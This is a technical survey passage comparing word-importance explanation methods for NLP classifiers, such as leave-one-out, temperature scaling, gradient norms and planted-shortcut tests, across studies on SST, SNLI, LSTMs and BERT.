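Wallace and colleagues report a failure that fits the counting explanation. When a review repeats its sentiment, for instance by praising a film in four ways, conformity leave-one-out may not assign significant importance to any word. After each deletion, the other three pieces of praise keep the review among positive neighbours. The map is then nearly blank, although the review contains more evidence for the prediction than most reviews do.

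Confidence leave-one-out also gives small scores in such cases, but they usually aren't zero, so normalising them still produces a map that highlights the praise. Wallace and colleagues therefore credit the confidence-based methods with higher recall. Conformity reduces clutter by discarding small effects, but on a redundant review leave-one-out may find only small effects.

### Cue words in textual entailment

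The second part of the study uses SNLI, in which certain cue words in the hypothesis give away the label because the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses fell into habits. For example, they often contradicted a description of people doing something by writing that somebody was sleeping.

For each label, Wallace and colleagues took the five words that other researchers had found most strongly associated with it in the data. For each hypothesis that had the label and contained one of these cue words, they ranked all words by importance, then averaged the cue word's rank. Rank 1 here is the word most important to the prediction, whereas in the "terribly" experiment it was the most negative word.

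| Label | Cue word | Mean rank, conformity | Mean rank, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | outdoors | 2.93 | 3.26 |
| Entailment | least | 2.22 | 4.41 |
| Entailment | instrument | 3.57 | 4.47 |
| Entailment | outside | 4.08 | 4.80 |
| Entailment | animal | 2.00 | 4.73 |
| Neutral | tall | 1.09 | 2.61 |
| Neutral | first | 2.14 | 2.99 |
| Neutral | competition | 2.33 | 5.56 |
| Neutral | sad | 1.39 | 1.79 |
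| Neutral | favorite | 1.69 | 3.89 |
| Contradiction | nobody | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Contradiction | sleeping | 1.64 | 2.34 |
| Contradiction | no | 2.53 | 5.74 |
| Contradiction | tv | 1.92 | 3.74 |
| Contradiction | cat | 1.42 | 3.62 |

Both methods ranked "nobody" as the most important word every time. Conformity leave-one-out ranked each of the other 14 words higher than confidence leave-one-out did, with the largest differences for "competition" and "no". Averaged over the 15 words, the mean rank was 2.13 for conformity and 3.66 for confidence.

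Individual conformity maps could help with debugging. In one example, the premise describes a man in a blue shirt, and the hypothesis is "a man is wearing a black shirt". The model wrongly predicts entailment, and the conformity map gives high importance to "wearing" rather than to the shirt's colour. This suggests that the model associates "wearing" with entailment and gives too little weight to "black", the word that makes the hypothesis false.

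Wallace and colleagues take the ranks as evidence that conformity leave-one-out is better at diagnosing biases in a model. This assumes that the model relies heavily on the cue words. "No" is associated with contradiction in the dataset, but the softmax classifier may use that association less than expected, especially if other words in the hypothesis also indicate a contradiction. Conformity could also fall sharply when a cue word is deleted even if the softmax prediction depends little on that word. For example, if training examples containing "sleeping" lie close together in the hidden layers, deleting "sleeping" moves the text away from a group consisting mostly of contradictions.

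Wallace and colleagues also judge the methods by different standards in the two parts of the study. On SST, they fault the baselines for highlighting "terribly", a word that a person would not hold against the film. On SNLI, they credit conformity for highlighting "sleeping", although a person would need to look at the premise as well. But reacting to "terribly" without regard to context is just the kind of superficial pattern that the SNLI experiment is meant to expose.

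A more conclusive test would plant a cue in the training data, as Eshuijs and colleagues did with actors' names, and confirm that the model uses it before comparing the maps. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) proposes a protocol of this kind, in which researchers first state which shortcut a model may have learned and then identify the method most useful for finding it. The study found that details such as whether a method uses logits or probabilities can considerably affect its performance.

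*Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations* (Rajani, Krause and colleagues, 2020) uses neighbours to look for such patterns directly. It compares texts by their representations in BERT's last layer and shows the closest training examples instead of scoring words. In one case, BERT wrongly predicted a contradiction, and most of the neighbours were contradictions that mentioned colours such as purple and black. A LIME map confirmed that colour words were important for the prediction. Wallace and colleagues, by contrast, had not found the neighbours of their SST and SNLI examples meaningful to people.

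Rajani and colleagues also tested whether the neighbours matter to the model. When they removed the 10% of training examples that the search retrieved most often and retrained BERT, its performance on SNLI fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% after removing random examples. They used a small version of SNLI with 1,666 training examples, so each example may matter more than it would in the full dataset. The result supports using neighbours to explain where a prediction comes from, but the experiment did not test whether conformity gives words faithful scores.

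### Temperature scaling

If overconfidence is the problem, a simpler solution might be to correct the confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that networks' probabilities can become less reliable even as their accuracy improves. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a single temperature $T$ before softmax, was the simplest remedy it tested and often the most effective.

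The developer chooses the $T$ that maximizes the likelihood of the correct labels in a held-out dataset. For an overconfident model, $T$ is greater than 1. Suppose a two-class model is right 85% of the time when the gap between its logits is 3, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.95. A temperature of 1.7 lowers this confidence to 0.85. Dividing by $T$ keeps the logits in the same order, so the model's predictions and accuracy do not change.

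Temperature scaling did not improve Wallace and colleagues' confidence leave-one-out maps, and calibrating the conformity score did not help either. With only two classes, temperature scaling could not have changed how the words rank. A higher temperature probably makes the clutter worse, because softmax then compresses small effects less relative to large ones. The failure of temperature scaling on SST is therefore poor evidence on whether overconfidence distorts maps in general.

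Temperature scaling had more effect in a study of image classifiers. *Calibrate to Interpret* (Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy, 2022) compared saliency maps before and after calibration on three datasets with 100 to 200 classes. The maps improved most for RISE and Meaningful Perturbation, two methods that use only a model's output scores. After calibration, deleting the pixels these maps highlighted lowered the model's confidence faster relative to its starting value, and the maps were less noisy. Calibration made little difference to the plain gradient and integrated gradients.

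The larger number of classes is one possible reason, since it allows temperature to change the ranking even for leave-one-out. The methods also differ from leave-one-out. RISE averages the confidence over thousands of copies of an image with random parts hidden, and temperature can change the ranking of these averages even with only two classes. For example, one part of an image might appear in two copies with logit differences of 10 and 0, and another part in two copies with differences of 3 and 3. At a temperature of 1, their average confidences are 0.75 and 0.95, so the second part ranks higher. At a temperature of 10, the averages are 0.62 and 0.57, so the first part ranks higher.

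A single temperature can also be wrong for altered inputs, because the developer chooses it on unaltered ones. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) measured how well confidence matched accuracy after removing parts of images or replacing values in tables. For one image classifier, ordinary temperature scaling increased the largest calibration error from 0.262 to 0.306. The largest error fell to 0.008 when they fitted a separate temperature for each level of removal, such as up to 10% of the input or 10% to 20%.

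The correction also improved the explanations in Decker and colleagues' tests. On a dataset about electricity, they removed the three features ranked highest with the correction and retrained the model, which increased its loss by 33%, compared with 24% for the three ranked highest without it. These rankings came from Shapley values, which combine predictions made with many different numbers of features removed. They also tested a method that removes one part of an image at a time, much like leave-one-out. The correction made its maps less sensitive to tiny changes in the image.

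Decker and colleagues did not test their correction on text. On SST, it could not change how leave-one-out ranks the words in a sentence. Each shortened version lacks exactly one word, so all versions have the same level of removal and get the same temperature, and the earlier proof still applies to their order. Only the signs of the scores could change, if the full sentence had a different temperature from the shortened ones. With ten levels, this would mainly affect sentences of fewer than ten words, where deleting one word removes more than 10% of the text.

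### Using negative scores to explain low confidence

Another response to the problem is to keep confidence leave-one-out but interpret its negative scores differently. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Looking Back at Model Explanations* (Chen, Du and Ji, 2022) uses words with negative scores to explain why a model's confidence is not higher. In one example, a model correctly labels a review positive with only 69% confidence, and removing "dreadful" and "hard" raises this to 93%. On this interpretation, a negative score for "terribly" in a favourable review correctly identifies a word that lowers the model's confidence, even though the word should not have that effect.

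Chen and colleagues used BERT and RoBERTa, calibrated by temperature scaling, on film reviews, toxic comments and senators' tweets. They removed the most negative words from 1,000 test examples per dataset, ten from each film review and five from each shorter text. Both leave-one-out and an approximation of Shapley values found words whose removal increased confidence, and the Shapley method generally did better. This may be because Shapley values also reflect a word's effect when other words are absent, which matters when several words are removed together.

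They also looked for patterns in the Shapley scores of RoBERTa on film reviews. Words that strongly supported one label, such as "great" for positive, often lowered the model's confidence when it predicted the other label. "Not" and "no" stood out among the words that lowered confidence but not among those that supported a prediction.

Finally, they asked people to guess the predicted label from the highlighted supporting words, and then to judge whether removing the negative words would increase the model's confidence. With leave-one-out scores, people did better on the second question in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. For BERT on film reviews, they answered the second question correctly 86.67% of the time and guessed the label correctly 63.33% of the time. This comparison probably makes the negative words look more useful than they are, because the method selects words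 whose deletion raises the confidence, so answering "yes" every time would usually be correct.

More recent work attributes other measures of uncertainty to words. In *XU-RS*, Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026) study classifiers that give each answer a lower and an upper probability. The gap between the two represents uncertainty due to limited training data, and a gradient-based method estimates how much each token contributes to it. They warn that normalising the probabilities can let other groups of answers influence the gap, and they provide ways to check whether a high-ranking token explains the uncertainty.

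*Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) applies leave-one-out to a different source of uncertainty, ambiguous phrases in the input. A phrase's score is how much settling its meaning reduces uncertainty when the meanings of all the other ambiguous phrases are already settled. Like leaving out one word at a time, this method has the weakness of considering only one context for each phrase, so the study uses Shapley values instead.

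Leave-one-out by softmax confidence is still used alongside these methods. *AISA* (2026), a system for improving safety in highway construction, scores each word in a written report by how much the softmax probability falls when the word is removed, the same formula Wallace and colleagues used as a baseline. Its developers intend the scores only for exploring and interpreting the predictions.

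## Arithmetic and word-deletion tests on LSTMs

Importance scores for film reviews are hard to grade because nobody knows how much each word contributed to a prediction. Arras and colleagues (2019) therefore trained tiny LSTMs on arithmetic, where the right importance of every input follows from the task. They also deleted words from SST sentences in order of importance and measured how the accuracy of a sentiment classifier changed. Of the two baselines, gradient × input did better on arithmetic and occlusion did better on sentiment.

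### Adding and subtracting two numbers

In the arithmetic test, a network reads a sequence of numbers and has to add or subtract two of them. Each number comes in a vector with two components. The two relevant numbers occupy the first component and all the others occupy the second, so a short sequence might be

$$(0,\ 0.7),\quad (0.9,\ 0),\quad (0,\ 0.5),\quad (0.6,\ 0)$$

If the task is subtraction, the right output is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. A faithful explanation would score the 0.9 at 0.9, the 0.6 at −0.6, and the two irrelevant numbers at zero.

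The networks had a single LSTM unit and 17 trainable parameters. Arras and colleagues trained them on 10,000 sequences of 4 to 10 numbers and tested them on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14. Only about half of the training runs on addition and a third of those on subtraction reached a good solution, so the researchers repeated the training until they had 50 accurate networks for each task. Since these networks make almost no errors, a wrong importance score probably comes from the explanation method.

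They then measured how well the scores correlated with the two relevant numbers and how much of the total importance (ignoring signs) fell on those numbers.

| Task | Method | Correlation, first number | Correlation, second number | Importance on the relevant numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Gradient × input | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.7% |
| Addition | Occlusion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.8% |
| Subtraction | Gradient × input | 0.98 | −0.99 | 98.3% |
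| Subtraction | Occlusion | 0.99 | −0.69 | 25.4% |

Both methods were nearly perfect on addition. On subtraction, the second correlation should be −1, but occlusion fell well short of that. It also gave the two relevant numbers only 25.4% of the importance, somewhat more than the roughly 15% they would get if importance were spread evenly across the 13 or 14 positions in the sequence.

Arras and colleagues left the gradient norm out of this comparison because it performed poorly. This is unsurprising, since the gradient of a sum with respect to each number is the same whatever the number's size. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference between the gradient and gradient × input with two investments, $100,000 that grows by a factor of 1.05 and $1,000 that grows by a factor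 of 10. The first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000, although its gradient is only about a tenth as large. The gradient is useful for deciding where to invest the next dollar, while gradient × input gives each investment's contribution to the total.

### Why occlusion fails on subtraction

Every training sequence contained exactly two relevant numbers, so replacing one with zeros creates an out-of-distribution input. Arras and colleagues suggest that this is why occlusion fails. It does less harm on addition, where a network can add up the relevant numbers as they arrive, than on subtraction, where it has to use its gates to track which number came first.

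This can only be part of the explanation, because most of the misplaced importance fell on irrelevant numbers, and zeroing one of those leaves both relevant numbers in the sequence. But it also creates the vector (0, 0), which never occurs in training either, because all the numbers had a magnitude of at least 0.5 and so every training vector had one clearly nonzero component.

The two tasks also differed in the signs of their numbers, which were all positive for subtraction but could be positive or negative for addition. If all numbers are positive, a gate can detect an irrelevant one by its positive second component, and it may respond wrongly when that component becomes zero. This would not work on the addition task, where irrelevant numbers were negative half the time. Training networks to add only positive numbers would help separate the effect of the numbers' order from the effect of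 their sign.

If zero vectors are the cause, leave-one-out by deletion should handle the irrelevant numbers much better. The training sequences varied in length, so deleting an irrelevant number leaves an ordinary sequence with the same answer, and the number's score should be close to zero. Arras and colleagues used only occlusion because Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, had found that deletion worked less well on a grammatical task.

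*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019), a book chapter that reports the same experiments, argues that a method that fails on the smallest possible LSTM is generally less suitable, though passing does not guarantee success on a complex model. But occlusion's failure may depend on how rigid the arithmetic data are. Film reviews have no fixed number of sentiment words, and the sentiment LSTM that Arras and colleagues tested was also trained on the short phrases in SST. A sentence with one word missing is therefore probably closer to that model's training data than an input with one number missing was to the subtraction networks'.

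### Occlusion and gradients on hand-built networks

*Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* provides another test with known answers, based on LSTMs with hand-set weights. One task is to decide whether a string contains an "a" somewhere before a "b", or one of three similar pairs. In "acb", only the "a" and the "b" matter. Two networks solve this task perfectly, one by keeping counts and the other by moving between a fixed set of states.

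On the counting network, occlusion and gradient × input both gave the right map for "acb". For "aacb", both gave each "a" a score of zero, because either "a" is enough on its own. This is the same redundancy problem as with "charming" and "delightful".

Occlusion and gradient × input both failed on the network with states. A zero vector happens to reset this network to its initial state, so zeroing any letter also erases everything before it. Zeroing the "c" in "acb" leaves only the "b", which changes the classification, so occlusion marked the irrelevant "c" as important. Gradient × input scored only the last letter and missed the "a".

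These results make it hard to call either baseline more faithful in general. Gradient × input was far better than occlusion on the subtraction networks, but it found less of the relevant evidence on the network with states. Someone explaining a trained classifier usually doesn't know which of these networks the classifier resembles.

### Deleting words from SST sentences

The sentiment test grew out of a 2017 study in which Arras and colleagues compared the squared gradient norm with another explanation method on the bidirectional LSTM released by Li and colleagues. The 2019 study used the same LSTM, which classifies 46.3% of full SST sentences correctly with five classes, and added more methods. The test works as follows:

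1. Take the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words and score every word once, using the correct class as the target.
2. If the LSTM classifies the sentence correctly, delete the words with the highest scores. Accuracy on these sentences starts at 100% and can only fall.
3. If the LSTM misclassifies the sentence, delete the words with the lowest scores. Accuracy on these starts at zero, and it rises when a deletion removes a word that misled the network.
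4. Measure the change in accuracy after deleting one, two and three words, and average it.

Arras and colleagues report each result on a scale where deleting words at random is 0 and deleting them by occlusion on the probability is 100. If $\Delta$ is the change in accuracy, this amounts to

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta_{\text{method}} - \Delta_{\text{random}}}{\Delta_{\text{occlusion}} - \Delta_{\text{random}}}$$

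For example, if random deletion lowered accuracy by 10 points and occlusion by 30, a method that lowered it by 20 would score 50.

| Method | Most important words first | Least important words first |
|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient norm (squared) | 35 | −18 |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 31 |
| Occlusion, logit | 96 | 50 |
| Occlusion, probability | 100 | 100 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 97 | 49 |

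Layer-wise relevance propagation passes a class's logit backwards through the network, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that fed into it until the shares reach the words. It matched occlusion on the logit in both columns but needed only one forward and one backward pass.

The standard deviations in the first column reach 16, so the differences between 96, 97 and 100 mean little. In the second column, the standard deviations are below 5 and the differences are much larger.

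### Why gradient norms cannot find opposing words

The gradient norm scored −18 when the least important words were deleted first, meaning that this order corrected fewer misclassified sentences than random deletion. The 2017 study had already found this with deletions of up to five words, and *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) found the same pattern for a convolutional network that classifies documents.

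The reason is that a norm cannot be negative. To correct a misclassified sentence, one has to delete words that count against the correct class. These words strongly influence the output, so they tend to have large gradients and rank near the top. The words at the bottom hardly affect the output in either direction.

The LSTM misclassified the very positive sentence "It never fails to engage us", apparently because of "fails". Suppose that the true contributions to the correct class are −4 for "fails", 0 for "it" and 3 for "engage", and that words are deleted from the lowest score to the highest. A method with signed scores would delete "fails" first. A method that uses only the magnitudes 4, 0 and 3 would delete "it" first, then "engage", then "fails". Random deletion among these three words would start with "fails" a third of the time.

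The same confusion appeared when Arras and colleagues ranked all the words in the SST test sentences by their importance for the class "very positive". The ten words with the highest squared gradient norms included "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully", and those with the lowest included "into", "what" and "that". The method also gave fairly high scores to "thrilling" and "master" in negative sentences and to "difficult" in a positive one.

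The gradient norm still scored 35 in the first column, so it does find influential words. In a correctly classified sentence, most of these words presumably support the correct class, so the norm's lack of a sign matters less. Gradient × input has a sign but scored only 31 in the second column. Its sign comes from the slope at the original input, which may not match the direction the output moves when the whole word is deleted. Ancona and colleagues found that gradient-based methods often got the sign wrong on a large image classifier.

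### Probability and logit with more than two classes

Occlusion on the logit scored half as high as occlusion on the probability when words were deleted starting with the least important. Arras and colleagues attribute the gap to softmax, which makes the probability depend on the logits of all the classes.

With three classes, the two can disagree about whether a word supports a class at all. Suppose that deleting a word raises the logits of both the target class and its closest rival:

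| | Logits | Probability of the first class |
|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | (2, 1, 0) | 0.665 |
| Without the word | (2.5, 2.5, 0) | 0.480 |

Deleting the word raises the logit of the first class, the target, by 0.5, so the word's logit score is −0.5, which marks it as evidence against the class. But deleting it also lowers the class's probability by 0.185, which marks it as evidence in favour. The scores disagree because the word lowers the first class's logit slightly and the second's much more. The positive score better explains why the model chose the first class.

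The derivative of softmax given earlier implies a similar rule for the gradient, which *ECSEL* (2026), a paper on classifiers built from explicit equations, spells out: a feature raises the probability of a class only if its effect on that class's score exceeds the probability-weighted average over all classes. In the example, adding the word back changes the logits by −0.5, −1.5 and 0. If the logits change linearly, the weighted average at the full sentence is

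$$0.665 \times (-0.5) + 0.245 \times (-1.5) + 0.090 \times 0 = -0.70$$

Since −0.5 is greater than −0.70, the word also supports the first class when measured by the gradient of the probability. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) similarly concludes that, for image classifiers, starting from the softmax output helps explain why a network chose one class over the others.

The SST results fit this account. For example, a misclassified sentence might have logits of (1, 2, 0) when the first class is correct. If deleting a word lowers the second logit to 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged, the model switches to the correct class. The probability of the correct class rises from 0.245 to 0.506, but its logit stays the same, so the word's logit score is zero. Occlusion on the logit therefore misses words that cause errors only by raising the logit of a wrong class. In correctly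 classified sentences, the most important words probably raise the correct logit directly, which would explain why the two versions differ so little in the first column.

A change that shifts all the logits equally could add to the problem. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* shows that the training loss has zero derivative with respect to such a shift, so training does not correct it.

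With two classes, the logit difference gives the same ranking as the probability. With three, the difference between the top two logits no longer does. Suppose deleting some other word from the sentence in the table gives logits of (2, 1, 1.8). The difference between the first two logits is still 1, so this word would score zero, but the probability of the first class falls to 0.457, further than in the first deletion. A measure that keeps the ranking is the log-odds of the class:

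$$\ln \frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = z_c - \ln \sum_{k \neq c} e^{z_k}$$

The log-odds compare the class with all other classes combined, and with two classes they equal the logit difference. Deleting the first word lowers the log-odds by 0.77 and deleting the second lowers them by 0.86, which ranks the words in the same order as the drop in probability.

### Judging leave-one-out by leaving words out

Occlusion on the probability performed best on the SST test, but the test favours it by construction, because both measure how the output changes when a word is removed. Arras and colleagues therefore chose it as the upper end of their scale.

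If the test removed only one word and measured the fall in confidence, no method could beat confidence leave-one-out, which ranks words by that same fall. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out that a deletion test limited to one token is leave-one-out, and conclude that deletion tests measure how similar two explanation methods are instead of faithfulness. They also found that which method scores best can depend on how the test alters the words.

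Ancona and colleagues express the same advantage through a property they call Sensitivity-$n$. A method has this property if, for every set $S$ of $n$ inputs, the scores add up to the effect of removing the whole set:

$$\sum_{i \in S} R_i = f(x) - f(x_{-S})$$

Here $R_i$ is the score of input $i$ and $x_{-S}$ is the input with the members of $S$ set to zero. Occlusion satisfies the equation for $n = 1$ by definition. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the methods they compare, including gradient × input and occlusion, satisfies it for every $n$ unless the model behaves linearly. In their experiments, occlusion scores agreed steadily less with the effects of joint removal as $n$ grew.

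The SST test differs slightly from the pure case. Arras and colleagues computed occlusion by zeroing embeddings but deleted the words in the test, though zeroing them gave similar results. The test also measures accuracy and removes up to three words, so another method could in principle score above 100. For example, suppose "charming" and "delightful" add 4 to the positive logit, whether one or both are present, and "fun" adds 1. Leave-one-out gives "fun" a score of 1 and the other two a score of 0. Its first two deletions are therefore "fun" and one of the other words, and the remaining word still adds 4. Deleting "charming" and "delightful" instead would leave only the 1 from "fun".

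The number of deletions may affect which method performs better. On a classifier of handwritten digits, Ancona and colleagues found that removing the pixels ranked highest by occlusion initially changed the output faster than removing those ranked highest by integrated gradients. After about 20 pixels, integrated gradients had the larger effect. Deleting three words from a sentence of ten or more is a relatively favourable test for leave-one-out.

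Occlusion also did well in a longer test on IMDB reviews. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) removed the highest-scoring words one after another and measured the remaining prediction score, where lower is better. On an LSTM, occlusion reached 0.440 and the paper's own method reached 0.461. Occlusion again predicted the effects of deletion well, but this test has the same circularity.

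On the hand-built networks, a method can score well on the deletion test and still mark irrelevant letters as important. For the network with states, the test removed the highest-scoring letter, recomputed the scores and repeated this until no relevant pairs were left. Occlusion had to remove 52.6% of the string on average, compared with 42.7% for the best possible order and 96.0% for gradient × input, which was no better than random. Yet occlusion marks the irrelevant "c" in "acb" as important. Broken sentences cannot explain this result, because every string of letters is a valid input for the task.

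Ju and colleagues recommend never using deletion tests to compare methods. That seems too strict for methods that do not delete words themselves. Layer-wise relevance propagation's score of 97 is informative because the method does not use shortened sentences, and the gradient norm's score of −18 reflects a real limitation. The test is much weaker evidence that occlusion is more faithful than gradient × input, since only occlusion has the advantage of deleting words, as the test does.

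Poerner and colleagues designed two tests that do not involve deletion. In one, they joined fragments of different documents and checked whether the highest-scoring word came from a document of the predicted class. In the other, a network predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural, and the highest-scoring word was supposed to be the verb's subject, such as "link" in "the link provided by the editor above". They tested versions of both baselines on LSTMs and several other networks, but instead recommended layer-wise relevance propagation, the related method DeepLIFT, and a variant of LIME that samples short stretches of the text.

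## Two comparisons that include BERT

Two later studies compared explanation methods on BERT as well as on older networks. Atanasova and colleagues measured five properties of the explanations. For *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, a team at Google Research planted artificial words in the training data and checked which methods found them. The gradient norm did well on BERT in both studies, and signed gradient × input did poorly.

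### Five properties of an explanation

Atanasova and colleagues used three datasets in which people had highlighted the words that justify each label: a version of SNLI called e-SNLI, long film reviews, and tweets labelled by sentiment. They trained a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT five times on each dataset, with different random starting weights each time. The table gives each model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the classes.

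| Dataset | Mean length (tokens) | Tokens highlighted by people | F1, convolutional | F1, LSTM | F1, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 27.4 | 5.3 | 0.768 | 0.793 | 0.892 |
| Film reviews | 834.9 | 56.2 | 0.773 | 0.567 | 0.856 |
| Tweets | 20.5 | 10.0 | 0.730 | 0.727 | 0.781 |

They measured these properties for each explanation method:

- Agreement with human highlights: whether the words that people marked come near the top of the method's ranking. The scores are for the correct class, even if the model predicts another one.
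- Faithfulness: how quickly F1 falls as the researchers mask 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the words, starting with the highest scores. The result is the area under the curve, so lower is better.
- Indication of confidence: how well a regression can predict the model's confidence from the gap between the importance scores for the predicted class and those for the other classes.
- Consistency between models: whether two networks with similar hidden activations on a text also get similar explanations for it. Some of the networks in this test had random weights, which ensured that some pairs were very different.
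- Consistency between texts: the same comparison for two texts in one network.

Finally, they scaled every measure to lie between 0 and 1 and averaged the five. These are the averages for BERT, where higher is better:

| Method | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.201 | 0.517 | 0.185 |
| Occlusion | 0.523 | 0.323 | 0.556 |
| Gradient norm | 0.781 | 0.687 | 0.696 |
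| Gradient × input, reduced by length | 0.796 | 0.676 | 0.754 |
| Gradient × input, reduced by mean | 0.364 | 0.432 | 0.307 |

Of the two versions of gradient × input, only the one reduced by mean keeps the sign, and it ranks words the same way as the usual dot product. Atanasova and colleagues conclude that gradient-based methods are the best for all three models and all three datasets, and that occlusion-based methods are the worst overall. Occlusion needed about 12 times as much computation as the gradient norm on tweets and about 120 times as much on film reviews.

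### What the average hides

Agreement with human highlights measures plausibility, so the averages mix plausibility with faithfulness. The two properties conflict for a classifier that relies on Morgan Freeman's name. A map that highlights "excitedly" scores higher on agreement and lower on faithfulness, and its average could equal that of a map with the opposite strengths. The average might help someone choose a method that is adequate in every respect, but it doesn't show which map is faithful to the model.

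The faithfulness results for BERT look quite different on their own (lower is better):

| Method | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 56.05 | 49.26 | 56.45 |
| Occlusion | 55.24 | 69.00 | 52.23 |
| Gradient norm | 38.01 | 49.05 | 39.29 |
| Gradient × input, reduced by length | 37.05 | 50.22 | 37.04 |
| Gradient × input, reduced by mean | 56.98 | 64.47 | 55.52 |

On tweets, occlusion's average across properties was three times that of random scores, but its faithfulness was only about four points better, roughly one standard deviation. It gained more from agreement with human highlights (0.710, compared with 0.573 for random scores) and consistency between models (a correlation of 0.255, compared with 0.003). On film reviews, the gradient norm had a much better average than random scores but nearly the same faithfulness.

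The baselines differed little in confidence indication on tweets. BERT is nearly always very confident, so a regression does well by predicting the average confidence every time. After Atanasova and colleagues balanced the data by repeating examples on which BERT was less confident, the mean error was 0.247 for occlusion, 0.255 for the gradient norm and 0.260 for random scores.

Random scores averaged a surprisingly high 0.517 on film reviews. Their faithfulness was close to the best in the table, and their correlation for consistency between texts, 0.127, was second only to LIME's. Random scores contain no information about the model, so these results cast some doubt on what the two measures capture on long texts with only 199 test reviews.

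Occlusion's poor average on film reviews is partly due to their length. Occluding one word among hundreds rarely changes the prediction much, especially if the review repeats its verdict. BERT also accepts at most 512 tokens, so it presumably never received the end of a typical review. Occlusion scores agreed with human highlights at 0.091 for the trained BERT, barely more than the 0.084 for a BERT with random weights. Agreement for the gradient norm was 0.188 with the trained BERT and 0.078 with the random one.

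However, uninformative scores should be about as faithful as random ones, and occlusion's 69.00 is far worse than random. The other faithfulness results suggest that the sign of the scores contributed to this.

### Reducing the gradient to one number

Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the mean does badly because averaging so many values smooths out their differences. Dividing by the number of components can't be the problem, though, because it affects every word equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. What loses information is adding up values with opposite signs. In this example, each word has four products of gradient and embedding components:

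| Word | Products | Mean | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, −3, 2, −2 | 0 | 5.1 |
| B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The output is much more sensitive to A's embedding, but the mean ranks B higher. BERT's embeddings have 768 components, so such cancellation can easily occur. The mean does correctly describe what would happen if A's embedding shrank slightly towards zero, because the four effects would then cancel. The length does not estimate the effect of removing a word, so the derivation of gradient × input gives no reason to expect the length to work better.

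The mean of the plain gradient seems to contradict this, because it did about as well as the gradient norm. On tweets, its faithfulness was 39.20, compared with 39.29 for the norm. This is likely because Captum returns absolute values by default, which can't cancel out in the mean.

Another method in the comparison, guided backpropagation, supports this explanation. It alters the gradient only where it passes through ReLU units, which set negative numbers to zero. BERT uses a smoother function, GELU, so guided backpropagation should return the plain gradient there. On tweets, the results for lengths match almost exactly, at 39.26 and 39.29, but the results for means differ, and guided backpropagation's 57.56 was the worst for BERT on that dataset. If both methods started from the same gradient, the means must differ because one method takes absolute values before averaging and the other keeps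 the signs.

On this reading, four of the nine rankings that Atanasova and colleagues compared ignore the sign: both versions of the plain gradient, and the versions of gradient × input and guided backpropagation reduced by length. The five that keep it are occlusion, LIME, Shapley values, and the versions of gradient × input and guided backpropagation reduced by a signed mean. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, every unsigned ranking scored better on faithfulness than every signed one. The dividing line was therefore the sign, and not the use of gradients, as the study concludes.

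This is odd, because a correct sign should help. Masking the words that support the correct class while leaving the words against it should lower F1 especially fast. On Arras and colleagues' LSTM, occlusion and gradient × input both did much better than the gradient norm when the most important words were removed first. That test removed at most three words, while this one continues until the whole text is masked, and scores for single words may not predict the effect of removing so many. This test may also have handled negative scores in an unintended way. At least one entry in the table is suspicious, because Shapley values for BERT on e-SNLI have exactly the same mean and standard deviation as random scores, 56.05 and 0.71. Until someone explains the pattern, occlusion's low faithfulness is weak evidence against leave-one-out.

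The results also depended on the type of model. On film reviews, occlusion averaged 0.589 for the LSTM, well above the 0.343 for random scores, but it averaged less than random scores for both BERT and the convolutional network.

### Planting a shortcut

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* opens with the example of a BERT sentiment classifier applied to a sentence containing the name "eastwood". The gradient norm gives this token the highest importance in the sentence, and gradient × input gives it the lowest. A developer who suspects that the classifier relies on names would not know which method to trust.

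To get a right answer to compare with, the Google team created a shortcut, a simple rule that predicts the label:

1. Choose a rule and the tokens it uses, which must not occur in the original data.
2. Copy some texts, insert the tokens at random positions, and set each label according to the rule. Adding these texts makes the dataset 20% larger.
3. Train one model on the enlarged dataset and another of the same design on the original.
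4. Test both on new texts that all contain the rule's tokens. If the first model is almost always right and the second is at chance level, the first must be using the rule.
5. Rank the tokens in those texts by each explanation method and check whether the planted ones come first.

The team used three rules. In the single-token rule, the presence of one token determines the label. In the token-in-context rule, a token determines the label only if a second special token is also present. In the ordered-pair rule, the label depends on which of two tokens comes first. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* illustrates the ordered pair with the invented words "zeroa" and "onea". "A charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets the negative label, while "a charming and zeroa fun movie" keeps its positive one. Some ordinary training texts contain just one of the two words, so the model cannot rely on either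 word alone.

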